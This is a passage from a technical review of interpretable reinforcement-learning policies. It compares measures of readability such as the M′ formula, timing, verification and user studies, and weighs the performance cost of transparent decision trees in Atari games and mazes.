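The policies described so far range from a single test for Boxing to a Pong tree with 384 tests, and papers present most of them as readable. Comparing them requires a measure of readability. Most measures in use are counts and timings that need no human readers, though a few small studies have tested people.

### One action or the whole policy

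Most of this work starts from *simulatability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's term for how easily a person can work through a model by hand. This covers both the effort of working out one action from a given input and the effort of taking in the entire policy. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), applies the term to a single calculation, which a person should be able to reproduce within a reasonable time and margin of error. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* applies it to the whole model and counts a tree as simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once.

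The two can differ enormously, as some of the policies from earlier sections show.

| Policy or module | Work for one action | Length of the whole thing |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Boxing tree | 1 test | 1 test |
| Evolved Pong tree | 2 tests | 3 tests |
| VIPER's largest Pong tree | about 9 tests, if balanced | 384 tests |
| Custode and Iacca's two kernels | 1.27 million multiplications | 150 weights |
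| Deep Q-Network for Pong | over 9 million multiplications | 1.7 million weights |

A large tree takes a long time to read but is quick to use, because each action needs only one path through it. The number of nodes, which many papers report, is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to work out one action. The kernels, by contrast, require a million multiplications, but these all follow one short rule. The same pipeline can therefore seem readable when measured by its length and unreadable when measured by the work per action, or the reverse.

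Lipton also distinguishes *decomposability*, which means that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* counts a tree as decomposable if its inputs are interpretable. Even a short tree fails this condition if it tests an input identified only as "Feature 12".

### A formula from a survey

Custode and Iacca measure readability with a formula that Virgolin and colleagues derived from a survey. The survey used 1,000 randomly generated mathematical formulas, and 334 people each answered eight multiple-choice questions. Virgolin's team recruited the participants through its own institutes, a Reddit forum on mathematics and Twitter.

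Half of the questions tested simulatability. In one, people were given the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) and had to choose which of four numbers was closest to its value for x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other half tested decomposability, for example whether a formula stays within bounds as one variable changes. People also rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale.

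Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four properties of the formulas and dropped every group with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 groups. They gave each group a score, the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, and fitted a linear equation to the scores:

M = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

Here ℓ is the number of symbols in the formula (variables, constants and operations), n_o is the number of operations, n_nao is the number of operations outside ordinary arithmetic, such as sine, and n_naoc is the number of those nested directly inside one another, as in sin(cos x). M is meant to be a percentage, and a higher M means a more readable formula. The equation accounts for about half of the variation between groups (R² = 0.55 in cross-validation), and its average error is 26 percent.

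For their work on decision trees, Custode and Iacca turned this into a measure of complexity by reversing the signs:

M′ = −0.2 + 0.2ℓ + 0.5n_o + 3.4n_nao + 4.5n_naoc

Lower scores are now better. The −0.2 term gives a score of 0 to the simplest possible policy, a single constant, which has one symbol and no operations. The score can grow without limit as the model gets larger.

M has an advantage over counting symbols because it is based on answers that people got right or wrong. Virgolin and colleagues also used it to guide genetic programming on 13 data sets. At the same point on the trade-off between accuracy and readability, the resulting formulas were as accurate as those evolved for small size, or significantly more accurate. Virgolin and colleagues also judged the formulas "arguably" more interpretable, an opinion they did not base on a second survey.

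Using a single equation also assumes that all readers find the same things difficult. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), a follow-up by the same group, instead estimates readability from the individual user's feedback while evolution is running. In simulated tests, the estimate improved faster when the software requested feedback on the formulas whose readability was most uncertain.

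### Scoring the Boxing tree

The M′ score of the evolved Boxing tree depends on how one counts an "if", because the survey's formulas contained none. One reasonable rule is to treat the tree as a nested formula:

if( y_player < y_opponent, PUNCH, UP )

Under this rule, "if" and "<" are both operations outside ordinary arithmetic, and having one directly inside the other counts as one composition. The formula then has six symbols (the two operations, two coordinates and two actions), so ℓ = 6, n_o = 2, n_nao = 2 and n_naoc = 1:

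M′ = −0.2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 3.4 × 2 + 4.5 × 1 = 13.3

Other counting rules are just as defensible. Treating "if" as part of the tree's layout rather than as an operation gives a score of 4.7. Taking n_naoc as the length of the chain, so that two nested operations count as 2, gives 17.8. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the same way. By the first rule, the Pong tree with three tests scores 35.4.

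More than half of the Boxing score comes from the 3.4 points added for each operation outside ordinary arithmetic. In the survey, that penalty reflected the difficulty of operations such as sine and cosine. Most people find it much easier to compare two numbers than to estimate a cosine, so M′ probably overstates the difficulty of trees relative to polynomials. INSIGHT's equations consist of sums, products and powers, so they would mostly avoid the penalty if powers count as arithmetic, although they are harder to follow than a small tree.

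### 10² against 10⁷

Custode and Iacca report M′ scores of around 10² for their image pipelines and around 10⁷ for the best neural networks. They give only orders of magnitude, but a rough calculation shows how such numbers could arise.

A kernel multiplies 75 weights by 75 pixel values and adds the products. That makes 149 operations and 299 symbols, which add 0.2 × 299 + 0.5 × 149 = 134.3 points. Two kernels, two searches for a maximum and the Boxing tree come to about 290 points, which matches the published figure of 10². This total counts each kernel once, although the module applies it at 8,464 positions. Counting every position gives about 2.3 million points.

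The same choice arises for a Deep Q-Network. Each multiplication comes with roughly one addition, so the pair contributes two operations and four symbols, or 1.8 points.

| | Each weight counted once | Every calculation counted |
|---|---|---|
| Two kernels and the Boxing tree | 290 | 2.3 million |
| Deep Q-Network for Pong | 3 million | 16 million |
| Ratio | about 10,000 | about 7 |

The pipeline is simpler by either method, but the difference looks overwhelming only in the left-hand column. The published ratio of 100,000 would be fair if the comparison networks reached 10⁷ with each weight counted once, as some of the more recent ones may. The same ratio would also result from counting the kernels' weights once but the networks' calculations at every position, which would be unfair.

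Counting each weight once is the better choice for a human reader, who needs to understand a repeated rule only once. But convolutional networks also reuse their weights across the image, so each of their shared weights should be counted once too.

The survey can't support either number, because its formulas were trees at most four levels deep. Such a formula has at most 31 symbols if the top level counts as zero, while a single kernel has 299. Virgolin and colleagues capped evolved formulas at 100 symbols because anything longer would "definitely" not be interpretable, and ML-PIE set the limit at 25. On the original scale from 0 to 100, a single kernel would score 79.1 − 134.3 = −55.2.

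An M′ of 290 is therefore well outside the range the survey measured, and 10⁷ is much further outside it. The scores show that the network has far more parts, but not that it is thousands of times harder to read, since a person who can't understand a formula with 300 symbols won't do noticeably worse with one with three million.

The kernels also account for over 90 percent of the pipeline's score. Replacing the Boxing tree with the Pong tree would raise the total only from about 290 to about 312, so M′ differs little between a decision module with one test and one with three. In practice, people read the tree and check the kernels by watching where they land in the image, and M′ doesn't measure that work.

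### Timing the computer

Another approach is to measure how long a computer takes to choose an action, on the theory that more calculation means more for a person to follow. For INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues timed policies on an ordinary laptop processor:

| Form of the policy | Average time per action |
|---|---|
| Plain Python program | 79 microseconds |
| Tree in the scikit-learn software library | 236 microseconds |
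| Neural network in the PyTorch software library | 466 microseconds |

The Python program and the scikit-learn tree come from the same distillation, and one is a translation of the other. They should be about equally hard to read, apart from some pruning, but one takes three times as long to run. The timing therefore reflects the software library as well as the policy.

It also makes the network look too simple. To choose an action, a network with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 units and six actions performs 20 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 6 = 5,760 multiplications, whereas a balanced tree with 64 tests needs about six comparisons. The network took only six times as long as the program because PyTorch does many multiplications at once, which a person working by hand can't do.

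Some of the same researchers dealt with this problem in a much larger experiment in 2025. They distilled neural experts into about 40,000 policies of several types and sizes, then translated each one into plain Python that performs its operations one after another. For a single unit of a neural network, the translation would look something like this (the numbers are invented):

```
h1 = 0.8 * ball_y - 0.7 * paddle_y + 0.1
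if h1 < 0:
    h1 = 0
```

A network with two layers of 64 units needs 128 such blocks, most with far more than two terms. Each multiplication now adds to the total time, as it would for a person doing the calculation.

The researchers measured each translated program's running time and its size in bytes. Running time is a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Using both measures, a large tree can be rated easy to use but hard to read, a difference that a single score such as M′ would hide.

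The resulting order of policy types agrees broadly with the conclusions of earlier user studies. This supports the method, but those studies mostly compare very different policies, such as a tree and a neural network. A measure could rank those correctly and still be unreliable for the kind of choice designers face, such as between a tree with 16 tests and a linear formula with 20 terms.

### Pong with 20 inputs, Seaquest with 180

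With so many policies, the researchers could plot reward against readability for each task. No type of policy gave the best combination of the two on every task, so a designer can't simply settle on trees or linear formulas in advance. More readable policies sometimes earned more reward than less readable ones.

Some short, fast programs played well in the Atari game Pong, where the policy receives 20 numbers, but none did in Seaquest, where it receives 180. The number of inputs may not explain the difference, because Seaquest also requires the player to shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for oxygen. A game with many objects and one simple goal would better test whether the number of inputs is the problem.

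In both games, the emulator's object lists supplied the positions, so the curves show only how hard it is to make the decisions readable and exclude the difficulty of finding objects in the image. An image policy that looks just as readable on such a curve also needs a vision module, which has its own length, running time and errors.

Adding the vision module to the measurement would raise the same problem as with M′. Custode and Iacca's two kernels each perform 149 operations at 8,464 positions, or about 2.5 million operations in total. Writing out every operation in sequence would produce a very large file, although a loop expresses the same calculation in a few lines. Plain sequential code is a sensible common format for small trees and networks that receive short lists of numbers, but a poor one for anything that applies one rule across an image.

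### How long it takes to prove something

Readable policies should also be easier for a person or a program to check, for example by proving that a policy never accelerates when the car ahead is close. The 2025 experiment tested this by measuring how long policies took to verify, and those that the two measures rated as more readable took less time.

Decision trees are easy to verify because each leaf covers a simple region of possible inputs. For example, someone can check whether the Boxing policy ever punches while the opponent is more than 30 rows away by looking at the only leaf that contains PUNCH. That leaf covers every case in which the player is higher than the opponent, including gaps of 50 rows, so the policy does punch from that far away. For a larger tree, the software checks the leaves one by one.

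*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, by Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), shows that the time needed to verify its trees grows in proportion to their size. Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion of cases in the worst case. Each unit in a typical network can be active or inactive, so 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, and the network can behave differently in each.

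Kohler and colleagues cite a proof that certain questions about a model's decisions can be answered efficiently for decision trees but not for networks with several layers. One such question is what is the smallest change to the input that would make the model choose a different action.

Verification time has a practical use and a clear meaning, but it measures what software can check. A solver can easily handle a tree of 384 tests that a person couldn't take in. Verification time also depends on what is being proved. Proving something about one decision requires only the policy, but proving that a policy never loses also requires equations for the game, which Bastani and colleagues lacked for Atari Pong.

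### People with a tree in front of them

A direct way to measure simulatability is to give people a policy and an input and ask them what action the policy would take. Paleja and colleagues did this with 34 people, whose average age was 25. They used Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) that drove a simulated car. Each leaf of an ICCT holds a short formula for each output, such as acceleration, instead of the fixed action found in a leaf of an ordinary decision tree.

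A tree that the same method produced for LunarLander shows what such a calculation involves. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the leaf gives

main engine = 2.1 × angle + 0.2
side engine = 9.8 × angle − 0.5

For an angle of 0.1, the main engine gets 0.41 and the side engine 0.48.

In the driving study, each participant worked with a tree, a written paragraph with the same rules as a tree, and a neural network. For each model, they calculated the car's acceleration and lane change for three different inputs, for a maximum score of six correct answers. They also filled in a 13-item questionnaire on how interpretable they found the model.

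People calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001 in each case). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. This suggests that the rules matter more than the diagram, at least for trees small enough to write out in a paragraph. The results were similar for two driving tasks, a ring road with several lanes and a stretch of Interstate 94.

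The researchers expected people to improve with practice, especially with trees, but participants were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three inputs. They may have become tired, or the first input may have been easier because there were fewer cars on the road.

They also expected a picture of the traffic to make the models more interpretable. But with the picture, accuracy and ratings were slightly lower for all three models, and people took slightly longer with the tree and the paragraph. The picture may not have helped because participants could get every answer right by comparing numbers with cutoffs and doing the multiplication, without thinking about cars. It would have mattered more for a question like "will this car cut in front of the lorry?"

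An earlier questionnaire by Silva and colleagues had a similar design. They gave 15 people three policies for CartPole (a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network) and asked them to trace the decisions for five situations. The researchers timed the answers and asked how usable each policy was. To spare the participants a long and frustrating calculation, they removed the network's activation functions and reduced its weights to two values. The network was therefore far easier to work through than the ones people use in practice.

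Such studies establish, as expected, that people can execute a small tree more easily than a small network. They are less informative about trees with dozens of tests or pipelines with a vision module, where the answer isn't obvious. The samples are also small, and a significant difference between a tree and a network doesn't show how many tests are too many. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a tree's depth and the length of its leaf formulas relate to its interpretability.

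Ratings need particular caution because they don't test whether people understand a policy. The students who reviewed the MLES programs, for example, said they understood them, but nobody tested whether they did. Confidence, correct answers and understanding are easy to confuse, and each of these studies measured only some of them.

### Language models as readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Zahra Bashir and colleagues replaced the human reader with language models. One model explains, in ordinary language, a program that plays a real-time strategy game. A second model tries to reconstruct the program from the explanation alone. The score is how similarly the original and reconstructed programs behave.

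In a test of the score, deliberately obscured versions of programs consistently scored lower than the originals, which behave the same way but are easier to read. M′ and running time would also have penalised any version with extra operations, but the reconstruction test also checks whether the explanation carries enough information to reproduce the behaviour. If Pong's evolved tree were explained only as a paddle following the ball, the second model would write a policy that moves differently, and the score would fall.

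The method has a weakness that Kohler and colleagues also suspected in GPT-4's explanations of INSIGHT's equations. A language model has learned how people usually play popular games. If a program plays conventionally, the second model can fill gaps in a vague explanation with sensible guesses, so the program may seem more readable than it is. Unusual policies, which are the ones people most need to understand, would be a harder test.

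Language models have improved greatly since these experiments. A current coding model can follow programs of thousands of lines, which helps it find faults but makes it a worse substitute for a human reader. If the model can reconstruct nearly every program, the score no longer distinguishes a one-page program from one too long for a person to read. Researchers could address this by limiting the length of the explanation, so that a policy that takes ten pages to describe would score badly even if the model made no mistakes.

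### When the names are wrong

None of the automatic measures captures which inputs a policy depends on. Kohler and colleagues' edited Pong program, which replaces `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, has the same M′ score as the original and practically the same running time. It is one byte shorter for each replacement, because "Ball" has one letter fewer than "Enemy".

A wrong name does not affect these measures either. *CDT* (2020), a paper on tree policies, treats interpretability as a combination of variables that people can understand and a simple model structure. M′, program size and running time cover only the structure. Renaming every input in a tree "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on would not change the tree's M′ score or its speed.

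An understandable name can do more harm than a meaningless one if it is false. When the Boxing kernel labelled "player" lands on the opponent, someone who trusts the label may confidently make a wrong prediction, whereas someone who reads "Feature 2" at least knows that something needs checking. A user study with the usual design wouldn't detect the problem, because researchers give participants the coordinates as numbers, and participants would get full marks for comparing those numbers correctly.

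In a fairer test for an image policy, people would see the frame and the tree, but not the coordinates, and predict the policy's next action. The share of correct answers would depend on whether the module finds the objects named in its labels. Researchers could also check the labels separately by marking each object's true position on a few hundred frames and reporting how often the kernel's output lies within, say, three pixels of it. This figure should accompany any M′ score, since inaccurate labels make even a short tree less informative.

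### Predicting a whole game

Even with correct names, a reader can work out single actions correctly without understanding the policy. A participant could give the evolved Pong tree's correct action for six positions and never notice that, most of the time, the action doesn't depend on the ball.

Part of the difficulty is that the course of a game depends on how the game responds as well as on the policy. To predict that the paddle hovers near the middle, a reader has to apply the tree repeatedly and imagine the paddle moving after each decision. Predicting that it wins 21–0 would also require knowing the ball's speed, its bounce angle and the rule that moves the opponent. The tree contains none of this information, and no measure of its size or running time includes it.

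Small errors also add up over a game, so even a careful reader would rarely predict a long run of actions perfectly. But a reader can be wrong about many individual moves of the paddle and still know roughly where it will be, so a measure of interpretability shouldn't require predicting exact sequences.

Asking about behaviour that people care about would be more useful. Before seeing the policy play, a reader could predict where the paddle will spend most of its time, whether the score will fall if the opponent becomes invisible, and whether it will fall with sticky actions. The experimenters would then run the game and compare the results with the predictions. They would need a control group that knows the game but hasn't read the policy, because some of the answers are easy to guess.

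The same questions would work for a neural network with a saliency map or another post hoc explanation. Researchers could therefore compare a readable tree with an explained network by how well each helps people predict the agent's actions, without deciding how many symbols a kernel contains.

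## What transparency costs in performance

Custode and Iacca's pipelines lost Pong by about seven points on average when the frame skip was random, while the best neural networks win it 21–0. Making the policy readable may not be what caused this gap, since a policy can score badly for other reasons. Researchers also disagree about whether readable policies have to perform worse.

Rudin thinks interpretable models often perform as well as opaque ones, at least when the inputs are already meaningful. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) extended this argument to reinforcement learning in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, which proves that every maze of a certain kind has an optimal policy that is a shallow decision tree.

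The opposite view is that a short policy can't represent everything a complex task requires. Its best evidence is that networks excelled at Go, chess and Atari games while nobody had a readable policy of similar quality. Mansour and colleagues mention the same games but conclude only that the performance lost to interpretability there is unknown, because a good readable policy might exist that nobody has found.

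A single short policy that plays a game as well as the best network is enough to show that transparency need not reduce performance in that game. Failing to find such a policy is very weak evidence that it must, because the next search might succeed. Any loss also depends on how large the policy can be. Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that networks made of the most common type of unit are equivalent to decision trees, so a tree of unlimited size need not perform worse. It is still unclear how much performance a policy loses when it has to be short enough to read.

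### An optimal tree for every maze

The mazes in the theorem are grids with a goal and k rectangular obstacles, whose sides run parallel to the axes. The agent moves one square at a time, and every move costs 1. A move into an obstacle leaves the agent where it was. The same definition works in d dimensions, with d coordinates and 2d possible moves. Mansour and colleagues prove that a decision tree can always take a shortest path to the goal with a depth of order

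log k + 2^d

In two or three dimensions, the depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

The proof extends every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and adds lines through the goal. These lines cut a flat maze into rectangles, each either completely free of obstacles or completely blocked. The main step shows that some shortest path always leaves each rectangle at one of its corners. An ordinary route-planning algorithm can then calculate the distance from every corner to the goal, so the tree only has to find the agent's rectangle and pick the best of its four corners.

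In Mansour and colleagues' example, the goal is at (0, 0). One obstacle fills columns 3 to 6 and rows −1 to 1, and another fills columns 1 to 3 and rows −6 to −3. An agent at (2, −2) is in the rectangle between columns 1 and 3 and rows −3 and −1.

| Corner | Steps to the corner | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −3) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
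| (3, −3) | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The agent heads for (1, −1) and reaches the goal in four moves, the fewest possible.

The theorem holds because a maze usually has many shortest paths. An agent six columns and six rows from the goal, with nothing in between, has 924 of them. "Go sideways until level with the goal, then go up" takes very few tests to describe, while an irregular zigzag may need a test for every turn. Both paths are the same length, so choosing the simpler one doesn't reduce performance.

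Distillation doesn't have this freedom, because the tree has to reproduce whatever turns the network takes.

### Why a game screen is not a maze

Even for mazes, the theorem guarantees less than its title suggests, because it limits only the depth of the tree. With 100 obstacles, up to 201 lines in each direction can form 202 × 202 = 40,804 rectangles. The tree finds the right rectangle in about 16 tests, since each test halves the remaining columns or rows, and then chooses among the four corners in three more. But a tree built this way has tens of thousands of leaves, so a person could work out any one action but never take in the whole policy. Some of the tests also combine several coordinates. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) ask how Mansour and colleagues can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

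The assumptions rule out images because they require the agent to have access to its own coordinates, which an image doesn't list explicitly. If every number in an Atari frame counted as a coordinate, the 2^d in the bound would become 2^100,800, making the bound too large to be informative about readable trees.

The argument would still fail with a perfect list of objects. In the maze, only the agent moves, each action changes one coordinate by one, and the designer has the complete map before building the tree. In Pong, the ball and the opponent move by themselves, and whether a square is dangerous depends on when the paddle gets there.

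Mansour and colleagues allow one kind of randomness, in which every move fails with the same probability p and leaves the agent in place. This multiplies the expected length of every path by 1/(1 − p), so the shortest path remains the shortest. With p = 0.25, for example, a path of 12 moves takes 16 steps on average. Sticky actions are harder to handle because repeating the previous move can carry the agent past the point where it should have turned. The theorem shows that readable policies aren't always worse, but it doesn't estimate how much performance they lose in an Atari game.

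### Scores side by side

For games, the evidence has to come from scores. Wilson and colleagues evolved the table's 2018 programs, and Berghegger and colleagues evolved the 2026 ones. The SCoBots scores are for agents without human guidance. "Sticky" means sticky actions at the standard 25 percent rate, and a dash means no score for that game.

| Policy | Input and test conditions | Statistic | Pong | Bowling | Boxing | Freeway |
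|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-and-tree pipelines | images, no frame skip, no randomness | mean | 21.0 | 220.2 | 92.8 | – |
| Kernel-and-tree pipelines | images, random skip of 2 to 4 frames | mean | −7.0 | 189.7 | 48.6 | – |
| Evolved programs, 2018 | images, sticky | mean | 20 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 28.2 |
| Evolved programs, 2026 | images, randomness unspecified | mean | 19.5 | 172.2 | – | 26.1 |
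| SCoBots' distilled trees | objects from memory, fixed skip, sticky | mean | 17.2 | 106.6 | 97.1 | 32.8 |
| PPO network | images, fixed skip, sticky | mean | 16.4 | 102.2 | 90.3 | 33.6 |
| PPO network | images, fixed skip, not sticky | mean | 20.9 | 51.4 | 99.5 | 33.6 |
| Best published networks | images, conditions vary | best | 21 | 260 | 100 | 34 |
| Humans | the screen | mean | 14.6 | 160.7 | 4.3 | 29.6 |
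| Random play | none | mean | −20.7 | 23.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The fairest comparison is between SCoBots' trees and the PPO network in the row below them. Delfosse and colleagues trained both for 20 million frames in the same versions of the games. The trees scored higher in Pong, Bowling and Boxing and 0.8 points lower in Freeway, though only the Boxing and Freeway differences are large compared with the spread between runs. The trees got their objects from the emulator's memory, so the comparison suggests that a tree can choose actions as well as this network, but it doesn't measure any performance lost in finding the objects in images.

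The 2018 programs played with the same chance of a repeated action, so they can be roughly compared with those two rows, but they apparently chose a new action on every frame, which makes the controls more responsive. No other row has exactly the same settings as the pipelines' rows. The pipelines' scores without randomness are most comparable to those of the PPO network without sticky actions, but that network could change its action only every four frames. The 2026 programs can't be compared with the others without knowing their settings.

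The row of best scores needs the most caution because, as Berghegger and colleagues point out, papers usually report an average for humans and the best performance for reinforcement learning. The records for Pong and Boxing, at least, can't be beaten, because the games allow no higher score.

The results differ for more ordinary networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports scores for networks trained for 200 million frames with a fixed frame skip and sticky actions. Three of them scored 65 to 70 in Bowling, 94 to 99 in Boxing and 31 to 33 in Freeway. These scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

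In Bowling, every readable method in the table outscored these three networks. This is probably because points arrive only after the ball has rolled down the lane, so a method that learns step by step has trouble telling which action earned them. Evolution avoids this problem by scoring whole games, although the SCoBots trees, which were not evolved, also scored above 100. The pipelines with random frame-skipping scored 70 points below the Bowling record but about 120 above the three networks, so the performance lost to transparency depends on which network they are compared with.

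### Splitting the gap

To see where points go missing, it helps to write the gap as a sum. Let J* be the highest average score that any policy could reach from the images. J_V is the highest that any policy could reach from the vision module's coordinates alone, and J_T is the highest for a tree of readable size that uses those coordinates. The tree that the search found scores J. Then

J* − J = (J* − J_V) + (J_V − J_T) + (J_T − J)

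J* − J_V is the performance lost because the vision module discards information. J_V − J_T is the performance lost by keeping the tree small, and J_T − J is the performance lost because the search missed the best small tree. Randomness in the game can enlarge any of these losses. The third loss is not due to readability, because a better search would remove it.

J* is unknown for these games, so papers use a network's score in its place. That score can be far below J*, as it is in Bowling.

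### What the coordinates leave out

To measure how much the vision module lowers performance, researchers have to change the coordinates while keeping a powerful decision-maker. Grandien and colleagues did this with neural policies, whose Boxing scores fell by about a third when they trained on objects from a learned detector. Because the policies were neural networks rather than small trees, the loss comes from the coordinates or from the difficulty of learning with them.

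Delfosse and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance when they simulated a worse detector, but the simulated errors were random, so a policy can partly make up for them a frame or two later. A real detector tends to repeat its mistakes in the same situations, such as whenever two boxers overlap, and then waiting doesn't help. They also report that agents do worse if a learned detector replaces the true objects only after training, and that training with the detector from the start helps. Part of the loss therefore comes from a mismatch between training and use.

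A list of objects lacks some information, such as the walls of a maze, however accurate the detector is. A network given only this list would have the same problem as a tree.

Nobody has run the corresponding experiment on the evolved kernels, which would mean training a neural network on their four coordinates.

### From 1,024 leaves to 29

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured how the score changes as a tree gets smaller. They distilled each of the published neural policies they used, which covered ten control tasks, into a tree with at most 1,024 leaves. The inputs were short lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, so no vision module affected the results.

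| Task | Network | Tree before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous engine power | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simple tasks but earned only about half the networks' reward on the two robots. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves caused this gap. Controlling the robots requires a precise force at every joint, and a tree with a fixed action in each leaf can output only as many combinations of forces as it has leaves. In the standard LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it copied, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training.

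They then pruned the trees in three ways. The most successful method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least visited ones. If the score falls too far, it restores the batch and tries each half separately, because some rarely visited nodes are essential. A cut is acceptable only if the new score is at least

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_prev is the score before the cut, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest score allowed at any step. Γ is the original score minus Δ, and it keeps the requirement from rising after a lucky result. Suppose the original tree scores 500, with Δ = 25 and Φ = 400. The first cut must keep the score at 475 or higher. If the result is 480, the next cut must keep it at 455 or higher. Repeated cuts can lower the score further, but never below 400.

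In most tasks, pruning leaves from the tree lowered the reward slowly at first, then sharply beyond a certain point. Some pruning did not lower the reward at all, such as reducing the CartPole tree from eight leaves to six. In Acrobot, some pruned trees earned a higher reward than the original, possibly because the removed branches had only fit noise in the training data.

Ringer and Tokic list 15 steps for the LunarLander version with continuous engine power, in three groups of five. The averages in the last column were calculated for this report.

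| Leaves | Lowest and highest score | Average of the five trees |
|---|---|---|
| 654 to 1,024 | 218 to 237 | 226 |
| 116 to 126 | 137 to 164 | 148 |
| 29 to 33 | 168 to 206 | 187 |

The tree with 32 leaves scored 206, so removing 97 percent of the leaves reduced the reward by 13 percent. Luck may explain part of that score, since the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, and the results of single landings varied widely.

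Smaller tree size can't explain the dip in the middle. Adding tests whose branches all lead to the same action can turn a tree with 32 leaves into one with 120 without changing its decisions, so the best tree with 120 leaves is at least as good as the best one with 32. Unless the dip is an accident of noisy testing, the pruning method produced poor trees at a size where better ones exist. Even a study designed to measure how tree size affects performance partly measures the quality of the search.

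A similar difficulty affects the much larger experiment by Kohler and colleagues. Their distilled policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks but fell short on average on simulated robots and on Atari games with object lists. In the Atari games, trees tended to do better than the other distilled policies, including small neural networks, so the yes-or-no tests in trees were evidently not the main handicap. The loss came from the policies' limited size, the copying, or both.

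A small tree's performance also depends on what its tests can compare. SCoBots' trees relied on ready-made relations such as distances, so a small tree loses less performance when a designer supplies better inputs.

### Good policies that the search missed

Pong provides the clearest evidence of a failed search. The pipelines averaged −7, while the 2018 programs averaged 20 from raw images under sticky actions. A person can read those programs too, at least in principle, so readability alone can't explain the pipelines' low score.

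The controls were different, because the random skip usually delays a new choice for longer than sticky actions do. But a short policy can play Pong well even with slow and unreliable controls. SCoBots' trees won by 17 points with both a fixed skip and sticky actions, and INTERPRETER's Pong program needed only six tests. These trees had accurate positions, so the two remaining possible causes of the pipelines' failure are the kernels' coordinates and the search.

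A calculation by Delfosse and colleagues suggests one reason why the search is hard. A ball that hits the middle of the paddle comes back flat, and the opponent returns it easily. Only the outer three pixels at each end of the 16-pixel paddle produce a steep shot, and the opponent still returns about 22 percent of those. For a paddle at a random height, the chance of a winning shot is about

6/156 × 0.78 = 3 percent

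A tree that keeps the middle of its paddle level with the ball would return many balls but win few points. To score 20, it has to hit the ball several pixels from the paddle's centre. That takes only one extra constant in one of the tree's tests, but evolution has to find it using scores that also depend on luck. This might be why even the best pipeline with frame-skipping averaged only 7.42.

Breakout is an even clearer example, because readable code can play it perfectly. The programs evolved in 2018 scored very little, but the coding agent Codex later wrote a program that reached the maximum score. Codex's program is probably longer than the 40 nodes that evolution could use, so the comparison is not exact. Evolution may have missed such code because of the local optima described earlier.

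Results like these weaken the case that transparency necessarily lowers performance. Some of the poor scores from evolved policies were due to random mutation failing to find better programs, rather than to limits on what short programs can do.

### Randomness also hurts networks

The pipelines lost 28 points in Pong and 44 in Boxing when the frame skip became random. Randomness also lowers the scores of neural networks. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO networks with and without sticky actions, and found that sticky actions lowered scores from 20.9 to 16.4 in Pong, from 99.5 to 90.3 in Boxing and from 10,433 to 2,127 in Asterix.

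Reward clipping may explain some of this, because the networks without sticky actions also learned from rewards that counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are already 1 or −1. In Bowling, the score instead rose from 51.4 to 102.2, though scores varied a lot between runs.

The pipelines' scores still fell far more than the networks' in Pong and Boxing. But the random skip also made the pipelines decide less often, while the networks skipped frames in both versions, so the figures exaggerate how much more sensitive the pipelines are to chance. The search also caused part of the drop, because it scored each candidate by its luckiest pairing, which does harm only when scores vary.

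### Easier games, lower scores

All these scores come from the games the policies trained on. If a network relies on an accidental feature of its training game, its score there overstates what it can do, and any estimate of the performance lost to transparency based on that score is also too high.

*HackAtari (2024)* provides a way to check. The Atari games' source code is not public, so the software overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. This can recolour an object, stop the traffic in Freeway or produce the altered versions of Pong described earlier. By 2025, the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games.

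*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tests trained agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, without retraining them. Most of these variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. A lower score on a harder version would be less informative, because it might reflect only the added difficulty.

About 130 people who were not professional players took part in a test to confirm that the changes were harmless. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. People improved in 13 of the games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze.

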